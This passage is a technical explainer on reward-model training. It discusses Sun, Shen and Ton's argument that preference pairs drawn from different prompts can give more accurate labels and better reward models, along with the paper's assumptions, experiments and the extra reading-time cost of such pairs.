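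### Comparing responses to different prompts

One way to get pairs that differ more is to take the two responses from different prompts. The labeller might judge which response better answers its own question, even when the questions are quite different. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argue that the Bradley-Terry model does not require the prompts to be the same.

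They prove that, under certain conditions, labellers make fewer mistakes on pairs of responses to different prompts than on pairs from the same prompt. Some prompts get better responses than others, so pairs from different prompts have larger gaps in score on average, and larger gaps are easier to judge. For the proof to hold, the scores of responses to each prompt must follow a symmetric distribution with a single peak. This distribution must have the same shape for every prompt, although its centre and width can differ. The probability that the labeller is right must depend only on the true gap between the two scores, and must rise with the gap at a decreasing rate.

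In one of their examples, scores are normally distributed and a labeller is right about 67.5% of the time on pairs from the same prompt. Doubling the variance of the scores raises this to 72.5%. Using pairs from different prompts would have the same effect if average quality varied as much between prompts as quality does between responses to one prompt.

The condition about the labeller is the weakest part of the argument. It assumes that a person can compare a good poem with a mediocre piece of code as reliably as two poems if the gap in quality is the same. It also assumes all responses have scores on one scale. Comparisons within prompts can't establish such a scale, because the scores for each prompt have no natural zero.

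Greater accuracy isn't the same as more information, because a comparison with a predictable result adds little. Elsewhere in the paper, Sun and colleagues' analysis of how reward models converge similarly favours comparisons between responses with fairly close scores. The two results are compatible if the best gap in score is moderate, as in the calculation with one feature.

Sun and colleagues held the number of labelled pairs at 40,000. Six language models wrote two responses to each prompt, drawn from datasets about helpfulness and harmlessness. An existing reward model labelled the pairs, with errors added more often when its scores for the two responses were close. They then trained small reward models on these labels and had each one pick the best of 500 responses to each new prompt. The existing reward model scored the picks.

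Reward models trained on pairs of responses to different prompts chose better responses overall. To find out why, Sun and colleagues generated ten responses to each prompt and made two datasets. In the first, they paired the two middle-ranked responses, which were very similar in quality. Training on these pairs often failed to produce a useful reward model, and pairing responses across prompts helped a great deal. In the second, they paired the best response with the worst, and mixing prompts made little difference. Two responses drawn at random were nearly as close in score as the middle two, so Sun and colleagues expect similarity to be a common problem in practice.

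This fits the idea that a reward model needs responses that differ. A developer could get them by comparing responses to different prompts, or by collecting more varied responses to one prompt, for example from several language models. Responses to the same prompt are easier for people to judge, and comparing them doesn't require a common scale across prompts. The simulated labeller had such a scale automatically because it gives a number to any response, but that scale may have been partly arbitrary if the labeller had learned only from comparisons within prompts, as reward models usually do.

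Comparing responses across prompts also takes more reading time, which a budget of 40,000 pairs doesn't account for. In the worked example, the labeller has to read two prompts instead of one, so the choice takes 130 seconds instead of 100. It would have to be worth 1.3 ordinary pairwise choices to justify the extra time, and about 1.9 to match a ranking of four with r = 0.1. The disadvantage grows with prompt length. If each prompt includes a document that takes 300 seconds to read, a choice across prompts takes 670 seconds, while a labeller could rank four responses to one document in 466.
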